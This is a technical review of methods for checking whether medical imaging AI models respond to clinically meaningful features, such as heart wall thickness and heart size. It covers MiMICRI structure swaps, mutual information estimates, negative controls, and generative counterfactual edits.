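Of the two new models, the vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.816 and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, had 0.760. An earlier model that estimated the heart's dimensions from the X-ray and then applied a threshold had reached 0.79 on the original, unbalanced data. The confidence intervals overlap and the test sets differ, so it isn't clear that the new approach is more accurate.

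The researchers then estimated the mutual information between each network's features and five attributes: age, sex, the thickness of the septum (the wall between the two ventricles), the thickness of the posterior wall, and the diameter of the LV cavity. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. To estimate it, Pal and colleagues trained a small additional network, T, on pairs made up of an image's features, F, and an attribute, A. Some pairs were real and others were shuffled, so that one patient's features went with another patient's age, for example. Training pushed T to give real pairs higher scores than shuffled ones, using this lower bound:

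I(F; A) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T]

If the features contain no information about age, T cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, and the estimate stays near zero. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and averaged the results. In both models, the features carried the most information about age, followed by sex, the septum, the posterior wall and the cavity.

Pal and colleagues take this order as a sign that the models match clinical reasoning, since wall thickness defines hypertrophy and the diagnostic thresholds depend on age and sex. There are several reasons to doubt this. The vision transformer's encoder first learned its features by filling in hidden parts of chest X-rays, then stayed frozen while a small classifier on top learned to detect hypertrophy. The encoder's features therefore can't result from learning about hypertrophy. Some of the information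 about wall thickness may also just reflect sex, because men have thicker walls. The ranking is also not quite a fair comparison, because an attribute with two values, such as sex, can contribute at most one bit of mutual information, while age can contribute more.

The main problem with using mutual information for a directional test is that it has no sign. A model that raises its output for a thick wall can have the same mutual information as one that lowers it.

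A network can also carry information that has no effect on its output. For example, the last layer might contain a number that tracks wall thickness perfectly, but the classifier might multiply that number by zero. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) froze the features of disease models and trained a new final layer to predict age, race and sex. This worked well, but the paper notes that the original model does not necessarily use the information. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* likewise found that this kind of retraining is not enough to establish what a model uses. The same caution applies to the correlations that researchers often report alongside concept vectors.

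In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 230,697 chest X-rays from one American hospital. For each of 24 patient attributes, they tested how well a simple linear model could predict it from a network's features. They then subtracted the part of the features linearly related to the attribute, retrained the classifiers for ten X-ray findings, and recorded how much the AUROC fell.

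| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict and among the least important for the findings. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patient records was a much better guide to its importance, accounting for about half of the variation in the AUROC drops. The method removes only linear information, and a more flexible network could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUROC of 0.97. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis for five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, the order of importance stayed the same.

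However, demographic information in a model's features can sometimes be harmful. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed linear information about sex, race and age from the features of chest X-ray models and retrained the classifiers. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom a model labels healthy. With one set of features, the underdiagnosis gap between patients aged 40 to 60 and the largest age group shrank from 0.086 to 0.035. Kim and colleagues had found no such improvement in the gaps between age groups, but they measured AUROC, which, unlike underdiagnosis, does not depend on a threshold.

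### Whether a model can read the wall at all

A model must be able to detect wall thickness to respond to it properly. A tester can check this in a multimodal language model, which takes in both images and text, by asking it about the wall. *CardioLens* (2026) contains 13,494 questions about the heart MRI scans of 585 patients at a Chinese hospital, with answers taken from radiologists' reports and discharge records. For the 580 questions about the wall of the left ventricle, the model must choose one or more of five descriptions: normal, thinned, thickened, uneven or bulging.

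The researchers tested 24 models but did not report a separate score for wall thickness. Across all 32 kinds of question about what the images show, the models' F1 scores ranged from about 36% to 60%. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the model reports. The three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between roughly 44% and 51% on a subset of 100 patients. Their developers have since released newer models, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

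Several controls suggest that the models' main difficulty was reading the images:

- **A radiologist with the same images.** Models can take in only a selection of images from each scan. Given the same 32 images per patient, a radiologist correctly distinguished normal hearts, hearts damaged by poor blood supply and other heart muscle disease in 98% of 98 cases. The three models in this comparison scored between 35% and 38%.
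- **Written findings instead of images.** When three models received the radiologists' findings as text, without the name of the disease, their accuracy at diagnosis rose by 27 to 33 percentage points.
- **Questions without images.** On questions about scarring, removing the images left the F1 scores of two models almost unchanged. One of them did become less accurate without the images, 55% against 63%, so it was making some use of them.

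Gemma-4-31B, one of the stronger open models, classified 87% of patients with myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) as having hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the most common diagnosis in that part of the benchmark. It therefore diagnosed a thick-wall disease in most patients, regardless of which disease they had. Such a model might give the same answer before and after an edit to wall thickness, which would pass a lenient directional test.

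Asking a model about the wall is therefore a sensible first check, but a wrong answer isn't conclusive, because the model might fail to describe a thick wall in words and still respond to it when estimating the risk of hypertension. The check also doesn't work for conventional classifiers, such as the hypertension model of Guo and colleagues, because they can't answer questions.

### Outcomes that the image should not reveal

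Another check is to train a model to predict something the images should not show, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. If the model succeeds, the data must contain indirect clues to that outcome, and a model that predicts a real disease could be using similar clues.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health calls the models' accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on misleading language about AI, describes it as moderate for the beans.

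The researchers argue that the models found real patterns in the X-rays, but that these patterns don't show a link between knees and diet. X-ray equipment and markings differ between clinics, and so do patients' eating and drinking habits, so a model that recognises the clinic can predict diet better than chance. The models could also learn to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove such clues, with little success. Hill, quoted by Dartmouth Health, said that a model prevented from learning one of these elements "will instead learn another it previously ignored". Heat maps wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem, since the predictions came with what *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious saliency maps.

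Beer drinking is an imperfect negative control because it may be related to traits that are visible in a knee, such as sex and body weight. In a hypothetical sample where 65% of beer drinkers and 35% of abstainers were men, a model that recognised only sex would have an AUROC of 0.65 for beer drinking. A better control for the hypertension model would be something like the day of the week of the scan. If the same network, trained on the same scans, could predict the weekday, that would show that the images contain traces of how the hospital schedules its patients.

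Testers can apply the same idea to a finished model, without retraining it, by choosing a control feature. They compare the model's outputs with wall thickness and with a feature that should matter less, such as the thickness of the fat under the skin. If the output rises as steeply with fat thickness as with wall thickness, even among patients of the same age and sex, the trend with wall thickness is much less reassuring.

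### Why a blood pressure cuff would pass

A model that detects hypertension can give higher outputs for people with thicker heart walls without responding to wall thickness itself. People with high blood pressure have thicker walls on average, even when age, sex and body size are similar, so a model that responds to muscle texture or a stiff aorta will tend to show the same trend. Arm cuff readings would show it too, although they use no image. Testers can also match patients on texture and aortic stiffness, but they can only match on features that they have thought of and can measure.

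A failed comparison can be more informative than a passed one. If the outputs don't rise with wall thickness in a large group of well-matched patients, the model is probably not responding to the wall in the expected way, and it may not be detecting hypertension well from other features either. If they do rise, the model's behaviour on realistic images matches the cardiologist's expectation, but the wall may not have influenced the output.

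Testing whether the model responds to wall thickness itself requires changing the wall and leaving the rest of the scan alone. The trend in real patients is then a useful reference. Editing only the wall should usually move the output less than the same difference in thickness between patients, because the edit leaves the other signs of hypertension unchanged. If the output rises by 0.02 per millimetre across matched patients but by 0.15 per millimetre after an edit, the edit has probably changed something else in the image.

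## Exchanging heart structures between patients' scans

One way to change the heart wall in a scan is to replace it with the wall from another patient's scan. Guo and colleagues built a tool called MiMICRI to do this and tested it on their hypertension model. When they replaced only the LV myocardium, the model's yes-or-no label stayed the same in all 3,318 edited scans. Although this suggests that the model ignores wall thickness, the sign cardiologists check first, their other results suggest that it does not. The experiment could not show whether the model responds to a thicker wall in the right direction.

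The idea has precedents in work on general image classifiers. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) replaced regions of one image with regions of an image from another class to find exchanges that would change the classifier's prediction. It allowed any region to replace any other, but Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, required both regions to show the same part of the object. In MiMICRI, the regions are anatomical structures, and the user chooses which ones to exchange and which patients to take them from.

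### How MiMICRI edits a scan

The hypertension model is a 3D ResNet, a convolutional network that analyses all the frames of a heartbeat together. Guo and colleagues trained it on scans of 18,434 UK Biobank participants and tested it on another 4,609. Its accuracy of 0.87 is hard to judge because they do not report how many participants had hypertension.

The AUROC of 0.65 is more informative, and it is modest. *Deep Learning Analysis of Cardiac MRI in Legacy Datasets* (2021) reports AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.71 for detecting hypertension from the shape of the left ventricle alone, in 1,052 people from a different study. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but the shape of the left ventricle seems to contain at least as much information about hypertension as the ResNet extracts from the whole video.

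A segmentation program first outlines the LV cavity, the LV myocardium and the right ventricular cavity in every frame. The user then picks a scan to edit (the recipient), a scan with the opposite predicted label (the donor), and one or more structures. The MorphMix algorithm removes those structures from the recipient's scan, aligns the centre of the donor's structures with the centre of the removed ones, and copies the donor's pixels outwards from that point. All other pixels stay the same. Guo and colleagues call the result a counterfactual only if the model labels it differently from the recipient's original scan.

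The experiment used the first 100 scans in the dataset. The model labelled 21 of these hypertensive and 79 not, which makes 1,659 pairs with one scan from each group. Each patient in a pair served once as donor and once as recipient, so each combination of structures produced 3,318 edited scans. The three structures can be combined in seven ways, giving 23,226 edited scans in total.

| Structures replaced | Labels changed | Labels unchanged | Share changed |
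|---|---|---|---|
| LV cavity | 520 | 2,798 | 15.7% |
| LV myocardium | 0 | 3,318 | 0.0% |
| Right ventricle | 496 | 2,822 | 14.9% |
| LV cavity + LV myocardium | 639 | 2,679 | 19.3% |
| LV myocardium + right ventricle | 762 | 2,556 | 23.0% |
| LV cavity + right ventricle | 471 | 2,847 | 14.2% |
| All three | 782 | 2,536 | 23.6% |

### Clues from the combined swaps

Adding the LV myocardium to another swap raised the number of changed labels every time, from 520 to 639 when added to the LV cavity, from 496 to 762 when added to the right ventricle, and from 471 to 782 when added to both. It should have made no difference if the model's output did not depend on the myocardium. These are net increases, since adding the myocardium may also have reversed some of the changes that the other structures caused.

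Another measure of the myocardium's contribution is its Shapley value, the average number of label changes it adds when the three structures are replaced one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Of the 782 labels that changed when all three structures were replaced, about 168 are attributed to the myocardium, 282 to the LV cavity and 332 to the right ventricle.

However, the increases may come from the editing rather than the anatomy. Adding the myocardium enlarges the replaced area, moves its edges and brings in more of the donor's pixels, which may differ in brightness and noise. A model that simply reacts to disturbed images could therefore change its label more often.

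The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the whole table. Replacing both cavities changed 471 labels, fewer than replacing the LV cavity alone (520) or the right ventricle alone (496). Guo and colleagues note that replacing more structures generally had more influence, which is true on average, but only because of the swaps that include the myocardium. Perhaps a mismatch between the two cavities is itself unusual, and taking both from the same donor avoids it, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

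### Why exactly zero?

Replacing the myocardium changed no labels, which is odd. The swap brings in a ring of muscle with the donor's size, texture and brightness, and even an irrelevant edit usually changes a network's output slightly. The other swaps changed about 14 to 24% of labels, so some patients' outputs must have been close enough to the threshold to cross it.

Part of the reason may be that most of the swaps hardly changed the wall's thickness. *Extracellular volume quantification in isolated hypertension* reports a mean maximal thickness of 6.7 mm (standard deviation 1.2 mm) in 50 healthy volunteers. If thickness follows a bell curve, two random people from such a group differ by less than 1.8 mm, the width of one pixel in the original scans, about 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues also downsampled the scans, which made each pixel wider. Each slice in a UK Biobank heart scan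 is 8 mm thick, according to Cetin and colleagues, so the edge of the wall blurs wherever it slopes through the slice.

The copying procedure may also have failed. The myocardium is ring-shaped, so its centre lies in the blood inside the ring, and MorphMix starts copying from that point. Guo and colleagues do not explain how it gets from there to the muscle. If it copies only connected pixels that belong to the chosen structure, it would stop immediately, and the recipient's scan might remain unchanged. The model would then give the same label every time. Replacing the LV cavity as well would solve the problem, because the starting point would lie inside the area to be copied.

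This is only a conjecture, and the jump from 496 to 762 shows that adding the myocardium altered the images in at least some combinations. Subtracting each edited scan from the original and counting the pixels that differ would be an easy check. The code and two demonstration scans that Guo and colleagues published are enough to do this.

### Why this was not yet a directional test

Even with flawless editing, the experiment could not have shown whether a thicker wall raises the model's output, because Guo and colleagues chose donors by predicted label and not by wall thickness. Given the small difference in wall thickness that Elghazaly and colleagues found, the patient labelled healthy would have had the thicker wall in about 43% of pairs, or roughly 700 of the 1,659, even if every label had been correct. In those pairs, putting the hypertensive patient's wall into the healthy patient's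 scan makes the wall thinner, so a good model's output should fall.

Guo and colleagues also counted only changes in label, not changes in probability, so even a strong response to the wall counted as no change if the probability did not cross the threshold.

The table also combines swaps in both directions. All 520 label changes after replacing the LV cavity could have been from hypertensive to healthy, which would mean that 31% of the edited scans changed label in that direction and none did in the other. A model that labels any damaged-looking scan as healthy would produce that pattern. Counting the label changes separately for each direction would reveal it.

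The experiment did not include swaps between patients with the same label, which could have served as control edits. If such swaps also changed 14% of labels, the 15.7% for the LV cavity would mean very little.

Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) show how useful such a control can be in *What makes you, you?*. They took four photographs each of 50 people, swapped eyes, noses and mouths between photographs, and checked whether a face recognition network still identified the person. In the controls, they swapped features between two photographs of the same person, so the correct answer did not change.

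| Part replaced | Same person's part: correct identifications | Another person's part: still identified as the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Eyes | 94.5% | 32.9% |
| Nose | 92.7% | 91.6% |
| Mouth | 94.7% | 92.5% |

Replacing the nose with another person's lowered identification from 96.2% to 91.6%. Using a new nose from the same person lowered it almost as much, so most of the drop probably came from the editing rather than the network's use of the nose. The eyes clearly mattered for identification. For heart scans, the closest equivalent to the same-person control would be a swap between two scans of the same patient taken a short time apart.

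Finally, the 3,318 edited scans for each combination came from only 100 people. Each of the 21 patients labelled hypertensive received structures from 79 donors. If a patient's output was close to the threshold, almost any edit could change the label, so that patient alone could add as many as 79 changes to the count. Seven such patients could account for all 520 changes after LV cavity swaps. The increases from adding the myocardium could be due to as few as two to four patients.

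The zero is also imprecise, because the true share of patients whose label changes could be as high as 3% even if none of 100 independent patients changes label. Guo and colleagues also do not say whether the 100 scans came from the test set. If they came from the whole dataset, about 80 were probably training scans. A network's outputs tend to be more extreme on training scans and harder to push across a threshold.

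### What the two experts thought

Guo and colleagues discussed MiMICRI with two experts in three online meetings of about an hour each. One was a paediatric cardiologist with nine years' experience, and the other was a data scientist who had recently moved from brain imaging to heart imaging. Both found it more useful than many existing ways of explaining a model. The data scientist liked that it required less technical knowledge than heat maps. The cardiologist was interested in combinations such as a thick left ventricle with a normal right one, which would make more physiological sense than moving an entire heart into another body.

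The cardiologist wanted to exchange structures only between patients with similar clinical characteristics, but the data scientist thought this might be unnecessary if the model does not take those characteristics as input. The cardiologist's argument is stronger, because networks can estimate sex and body size from the image itself. MiMICRI lets users filter donors by age and other characteristics, but the experiment used every possible pair.

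The experts also looked at edited scans and accepted two of the four examples in the paper. The third had a double wall in the right ventricle, and the fourth had disordered structures. The cardiologist thought a double wall might not cause errors in a segmentation program but would probably affect a model that analyses the whole image, such as the hypertension model.

Before the meetings, the researchers had run their segmentation program on a random set of edited scans and found that it identified the structures well. This is a weak check because the same program had drawn the outlines for the swaps, and it can identify a ventricle even when the ventricle looks wrong. Guo and colleagues also do not report how many of the 23,226 scans had visible faults. Cardiologists could estimate this by rating a random sample mixed with unedited scans, without knowing which were which.

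### Why the wall and the cavity belong together

The cardiologist's main objection was that the LV myocardium surrounds the LV cavity, so nobody can change one without changing the other. For example, suppose the recipient has a cavity 50 mm across and a wall 8 mm thick, and the donor has a cavity 44 mm across and a wall 12 mm thick. The donor's muscle begins 22 mm from the centre, but the recipient's blood extends to 25 mm. The new wall therefore covers the outer 3 mm of blood, and the cavity shrinks to 44 mm across even though the user chose to replace only the wall.

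If the donor's cavity is 54 mm across, the new wall begins 27 mm from the centre. The old wall, which MorphMix has removed, began at 25 mm, so a 2 mm gap remains between the blood and the new wall. Guo and colleagues do not explain how MorphMix fills such gaps.

Replacing only the cavity has the reverse effect. If a 44 mm cavity replaces a 50 mm one, it leaves a 3 mm gap inside the old wall. Because blood is bright in these scans and muscle is dark, a gap that stays black could look like 3 mm of extra muscle. A larger cavity would cover part of the wall and make it thinner. Some of the 520 label changes after LV cavity swaps may therefore be responses to wall thickness.

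Doctors also judge the wall's thickness relative to the size of the cavity. *Age-Related Concentric Remodeling and Sex-Dependent Dimensional Variation in Left Ventricular Geometry* defines relative wall thickness as twice the thickness of the rear wall divided by the diameter of the full cavity. A value of 0.42 or more indicates concentric remodelling, meaning that the wall is thick for its cavity. An 11 mm wall meets this cut-off around a 50 mm cavity (0.44) but not around a 56 mm one (0.39). *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance in systemic hypertension* explains that, in MRI, doctors can instead divide the muscle's mass by the volume of the full cavity, with a cut-off of 1.16.

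The heart wall can thicken outwards, so Guo and colleagues go too far in the caption of their last figure when they call it geometrically impossible to alter the myocardium without altering the cavity. Patients can also have very different walls around similar cavities. In *Extracellular volume quantification in isolated hypertension*, the maximal wall thickness averaged 11.9 mm in 40 patients with hypertension and 6.7 mm in the healthy volunteers, while the volume of the full cavity hardly differed (71 against 73 ml per square metre of body surface). With a well-chosen donor, a tester can therefore give a patient a thicker wall around a cavity of the same size.

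### Is the method or the model to blame?

Guo and colleagues conclude that the zero is more likely due to the way the heart's structures depend on each other, and that nobody should treat it as a new medical finding. They are right to advise against treating it as a finding, but the dependence between structures does not fully explain the zero. A wall that does not fit its cavity should disturb the model's output more than one that fits, and the LV cavity swaps, which had the same problem, changed 520 labels.

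They also argue that the result contradicts known medical facts, since wall thickness is one of the first things clinicians look at. But those facts are about patients, and the model may not have learned them. A model that ignores wall thickness would contradict medical knowledge in the same way, and the test is meant to find such models. Ignoring wall thickness would not be surprising here, because few UK Biobank participants have thick walls and the muscle's texture may also indicate hypertension.

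The method is still the most likely cause of a result as extreme as zero in 3,318. The increases in the combined swaps make it unlikely that the model completely ignores the wall region, although a few patients could account for them. It is still unknown whether the model responds to a thicker wall in the right direction.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that edited scans don't need to look plausible, because someone auditing a model wants to know what changes its decision, even if no patient could look like that. They first find the pixels in a diseased scan that are enough for the model to detect the disease. Then, in a small region of a healthy-looking scan, they shift the pixel values step by step towards those values until the label changes. Their best version changed the label of 85% of 560 brain MRI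 images while staying within a set limit on how different the image could look.

They also tried pasting the important region of the most similar diseased image into the healthy-looking one, which is closer to what MorphMix does. This often changed the label too, but it replaced much of the original image and, in some skin photographs, the entire lesion.

Kelly and colleagues' argument is sound for finding weaknesses in a model, but a directional test needs an expectation based on what clinicians know about real hearts. A cardiologist can predict how the probability of hypertension should change when a wall thickens from 9 to 12 mm, but has no reason to expect any particular result for a heart with a double wall. Their method also keeps editing until the label changes, so it does not measure the response to a change of a given size.

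### A better version of the experiment

The most important improvement is to exchange the wall and cavity together, as one solid disc. The donor's wall then fits its own cavity, and the only edge between the two patients' pixels runs around the outside of the left ventricle. The tester should choose donors whose cavity diameter is within about 2 mm of the recipient's, so that cavity size doesn't affect the result. Donor and recipient should also be of the same sex and similar in age and body size.

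In *Learning a dynamic four-chamber shape model of the human heart*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the moving hearts of 95,695 UK Biobank participants in three dimensions. They summarised each heart in 128 numbers, which can be used to find donors with hearts of similar shape. The hearts differed mainly in overall size, which was related to wall thickness, chamber volumes, sex, height and weight. Randomly chosen donors with thicker walls will therefore often have bigger hearts too. The reconstructed surfaces were on average about 1.4 mm from the outlines in the scans, which is too far to measure small differences in wall thickness, so the tester should measure thickness in the images themselves.

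Placing the disc also takes care. In *AnatoMix*, Liu (2024) transplanted organs between CT scans to create training images, and shifted each organ to where it overlapped most with the one it replaced, which avoids relying on the centre alone. The septum of the left ventricle should also face the right ventricle. *Deep Learning Analysis of Cardiac MRI in Legacy Datasets* describes a network that finds the points where the right ventricle joins the left, and a tester could rotate the disc until these points line up. The frames need to come from the same point in the heartbeat, because one patient's heart may reach full contraction earlier in the video than another's.

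The tester then records two numbers for each edited scan: the donor's wall thickness minus the recipient's, in millimetres (Δt), and the change in the model's output (Δp). A plot of one against the other shows the response directly. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, the tester can summarise them as:

Δp = a + b × Δt

The slope b is the change in output per extra millimetre of wall thickness, and the cardiologist expects it to be positive. The constant a is the change when donor and recipient have equally thick walls, so it measures the effect of the editing itself. The invented numbers below show how three models might behave.

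| Donor's wall compared with recipient's | Responds as expected | Responds only to editing | Responds in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm thinner | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Same thickness | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| 3 mm thicker | +0.07 | +0.04 | −0.05 |

A count of changed labels might not distinguish these models. The real plot may also be curved, because thickening a normal wall should matter more than thinning it. The tester should therefore look at the points before fitting a straight line.

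Editing both scans in a pair helps separate the model's response to the donor's ventricle from the effect of the editing itself. Suppose the output rises by 0.06 when the patient with the thinner wall receives the thicker one, and falls by 0.02 in the reverse swap. If editing shifts both outputs equally, it adds 0.02 to each, and the donor's ventricle raises or lowers the output by 0.04. The report should still give the two results separately, because editing may not affect both scans equally.

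Transferring the donor's muscle changes texture as well as thickness, and both may be signs of hypertension. The tester can reduce this problem by pairing people with the same diagnosis, such as two people without hypertension whose walls differ in thickness for other reasons. Large differences in thickness are rarer among such pairs. Given the spread in the healthy volunteers, only about 8% of random pairs would differ by 3 mm or more, but that still leaves many pairs in a collection as large as UK Biobank. If the output also rises with thickness in these pairs, texture differences caused by hypertension are less likely to explain the rise.

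Some of these improvements are older than MiMICRI. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, copied small cubes from a patient's brain scan into the same position in scans of people with the opposite diagnosis. They recorded the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease instead of the label, and averaged it over several of these people so that no one person had too much influence. Copying by position works for brains because a program can align them closely with a standard template. But the cubes do not follow anatomical boundaries, so the result is a heat map rather than a response to a measured feature.

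No one appears to have published a repeat of the MiMICRI experiment with pairs ordered by wall thickness. Kelly and colleagues, who published a related method two years later, do not cite MiMICRI. For privacy reasons, the published code does not include the UK Biobank scans or patient data, so repeating the experiment requires approval from UK Biobank or another large collection of heart scans.

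## Generating images in which one feature changes

Copying a heart wall from another patient's scan brings in that patient's muscle texture and leaves an edge where the two sets of pixels meet. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, can avoid the edge by redrawing the scan. In principle, it could thicken the left ventricular (LV) myocardium in a patient's own scan and adjust the surrounding tissue to fit. But generative models learn from real images, in which many features occur together, so an edit meant to change one feature may change others too.

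### How a generative model edits a scan

The simplest generative model for this purpose is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a scan into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder turns these numbers back into a scan. To edit the scan, the user changes some of the numbers before decoding them. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* uses a chest X-ray classifier to determine the change. The software calculates how the classifier's output depends on the latent numbers, then shifts them in the direction that raises or lowers that output.

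A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they compete. A generator creates images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for them to pass as real. Adding an encoder lets the generator start from a particular patient's scan.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the software mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

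x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step number t increases, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so noise gradually replaces the image. For example, when ᾱ_t is 0.64, the image has a weight of 0.8 and the noise a weight of 0.6. The network learns to estimate the noise at every step. To edit a scan, the user adds some noise and then has the network remove it under a new instruction, such as "no enlarged heart".

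Adding too little noise leaves the scan almost unchanged, while adding too much can turn it into a scan of a different person. *Mediffusion* (Kaleta, Skierś and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds only 50 to 300 steps of noise.

### Changing the feature or changing the prediction

In a directional test, the tester changes the feature and checks how the prediction changes. Many studies with generative models instead train the generator to produce an image for which the classifier gives a chosen output, such as 0.90 rather than 0.40, and then look for what changed in the image.

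Working backwards from the prediction can uncover features that nobody thought to test, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them. Suppose the generator makes the heart muscle brighter and the wall thicker, and the classifier's output rises by 0.50. The brightness might account for a rise of 0.55 and the thickness for a fall of 0.05. The wall thickens as the prediction rises, as a cardiologist would expect, even though the classifier responds to thickness in the wrong direction.

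A generator trained to change a classifier's output may also learn to add faint pixel patterns that affect that classifier but are unrelated to anatomy. Running the edited images through a second, independently trained classifier can help detect these patterns.

### Heart size and predicted cardiomegaly

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, the best-known study of this kind on heart size, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on about 198,000 chest X-rays to detect 14 findings. One of these was cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which the classifier detected with an AUROC of 0.87. They then trained a GAN that takes an X-ray and a target probability and produces a version of the X-ray to which the classifier should give that probability.

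The researchers selected X-rays with a predicted probability of cardiomegaly below 0.2 and pushed the prediction towards 1. They also selected X-rays with a predicted probability above 0.8 and pushed the prediction towards 0. In 91% of cases, the output moved by more than 0.8.

To check whether the anatomy had changed too, they measured the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A heart 14 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide has a ratio of 0.47, and a ratio above 0.5 indicates cardiomegaly. On average, the ratio rose when they pushed the prediction up and fell when they pushed it down, with p-values below 0.0001. These p-values show that the average change was not zero, but in a large sample even a rise from 0.480 to 0.483, which would hardly matter to a radiologist, could be statistically significant.

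The GAN also changed parts of the image that it should have left alone. A detection program found the patient's pacemaker in only 52% of the edited images, although the researchers had designed the training to preserve such devices. Without that design, the program found it in 40%. The program was only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were still there. Singla and colleagues found that pacemakers had little influence on the classifier, so the GAN was probably failing to reproduce small details rather than removing something the classifier relied on.

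Twelve radiology residents also compared different explanations of the classifier's decisions on six X-rays. In 57% of their 72 answers, they chose the GAN's videos of gradually changing X-rays as the most helpful. But in 17 answers, they mentioned changes in density or other features unrelated to cardiomegaly. The researchers suspect that the classifier uses these features as shortcuts, but the generator could also have introduced the changes by itself.

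### A red dot that the classifier never saw

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a classifier on skin images to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. None of these images had a red dot in the corner. The researchers then trained two generators on a set of images in which every melanoma image had one.

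One generator followed an older design by Singla's group, in which the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that have a similar predicted probability. This generator altered the red dot when it changed the prediction, so an investigator might have concluded that the classifier relied on red dots. The other generator, whose discriminator compares the edited image with real images in general, did not change the dot.

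The cardiomegaly study used the older kind of discriminator. The hearts in its edited images may therefore have widened partly because X-rays with a high predicted probability of cardiomegaly usually show wide hearts, rather than because the classifier responds to width. A better test would be widening the heart without using the classifier, then measuring how the prediction changes.

DeGrave and colleagues used the improved design to examine five skin cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps. For each original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other because any marks the generator leaves on every image should appear in both. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, described the differences for 100 dermoscopic images, taken through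 a magnifying skin microscope, and 92 ordinary photographs.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images | yes, as a sign of melanoma |
| Pinker background skin, dermoscopic images | more benign for the classifier DeepDerm, more malignant for the app Scanoma | not an established sign |
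| Hair on the background skin, dermoscopic images | usually more benign | not an established sign |
| Darker background skin, ordinary photographs | more malignant | not an established sign |

ModelDerm is the exception in the first row, and its developers trained it only on ordinary photographs. The last row is worrying because darker skin could raise the predicted risk. The generated images do not show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself or to dim lighting, since both darken the background.

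The researchers then tested one of these findings without a generator. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula and recorded the predictions. Pinker images again received lower malignancy predictions from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm. This is strong evidence for the direction of the effect, but the researchers could confirm only the colour finding this way, because they knew of no reliable method for changing most of the other features, such as the pattern of pigment, one at a time.

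How often the dermatologists noticed a difference does not measure how strongly it affects a classifier, because a subtle change can have a large effect and a common, easily seen one can have little. The images were also a selected group, because each had to produce clean, successful edits for all five classifiers.

Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

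### Searching a generator for features

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a directional test. It covers eight prediction tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outer eye. The researchers used a GAN with many internal settings, each of which tends to control one visual attribute. They changed one setting at a time by a fixed amount and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

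They kept the settings that most often changed the output by more than 0.15, and a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists tried to identify what each one represented. Several of the effects matched medical knowledge. Enlarging the left ventricle in a chest X-ray raised the predicted probability of an abnormality. In photographs of the retina from UK Biobank, narrower small arteries raised the predicted probability of a systolic blood pressure of at least 140, as eye doctors would expect. The AUROC for this task was 0.778.

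Other results looked like shortcuts. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The same change raised the predicted probability that the person was female, and women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin.

The way patients were selected for a dataset can explain a surprising direction. A pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age, lowered the classifier's predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes, although the blood marker for poor control tends to rise with age. The photographs came from an eye screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were therefore healthier than average. If so, the classifier had learned a pattern that might not hold in a general clinic.

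The study cannot provide a violation rate, because Lang and colleagues removed settings that moved the prediction in opposite directions in different images. They did this to exclude edits that made images unrealistic, but this step could also have excluded features to which the classifier responds inconsistently.

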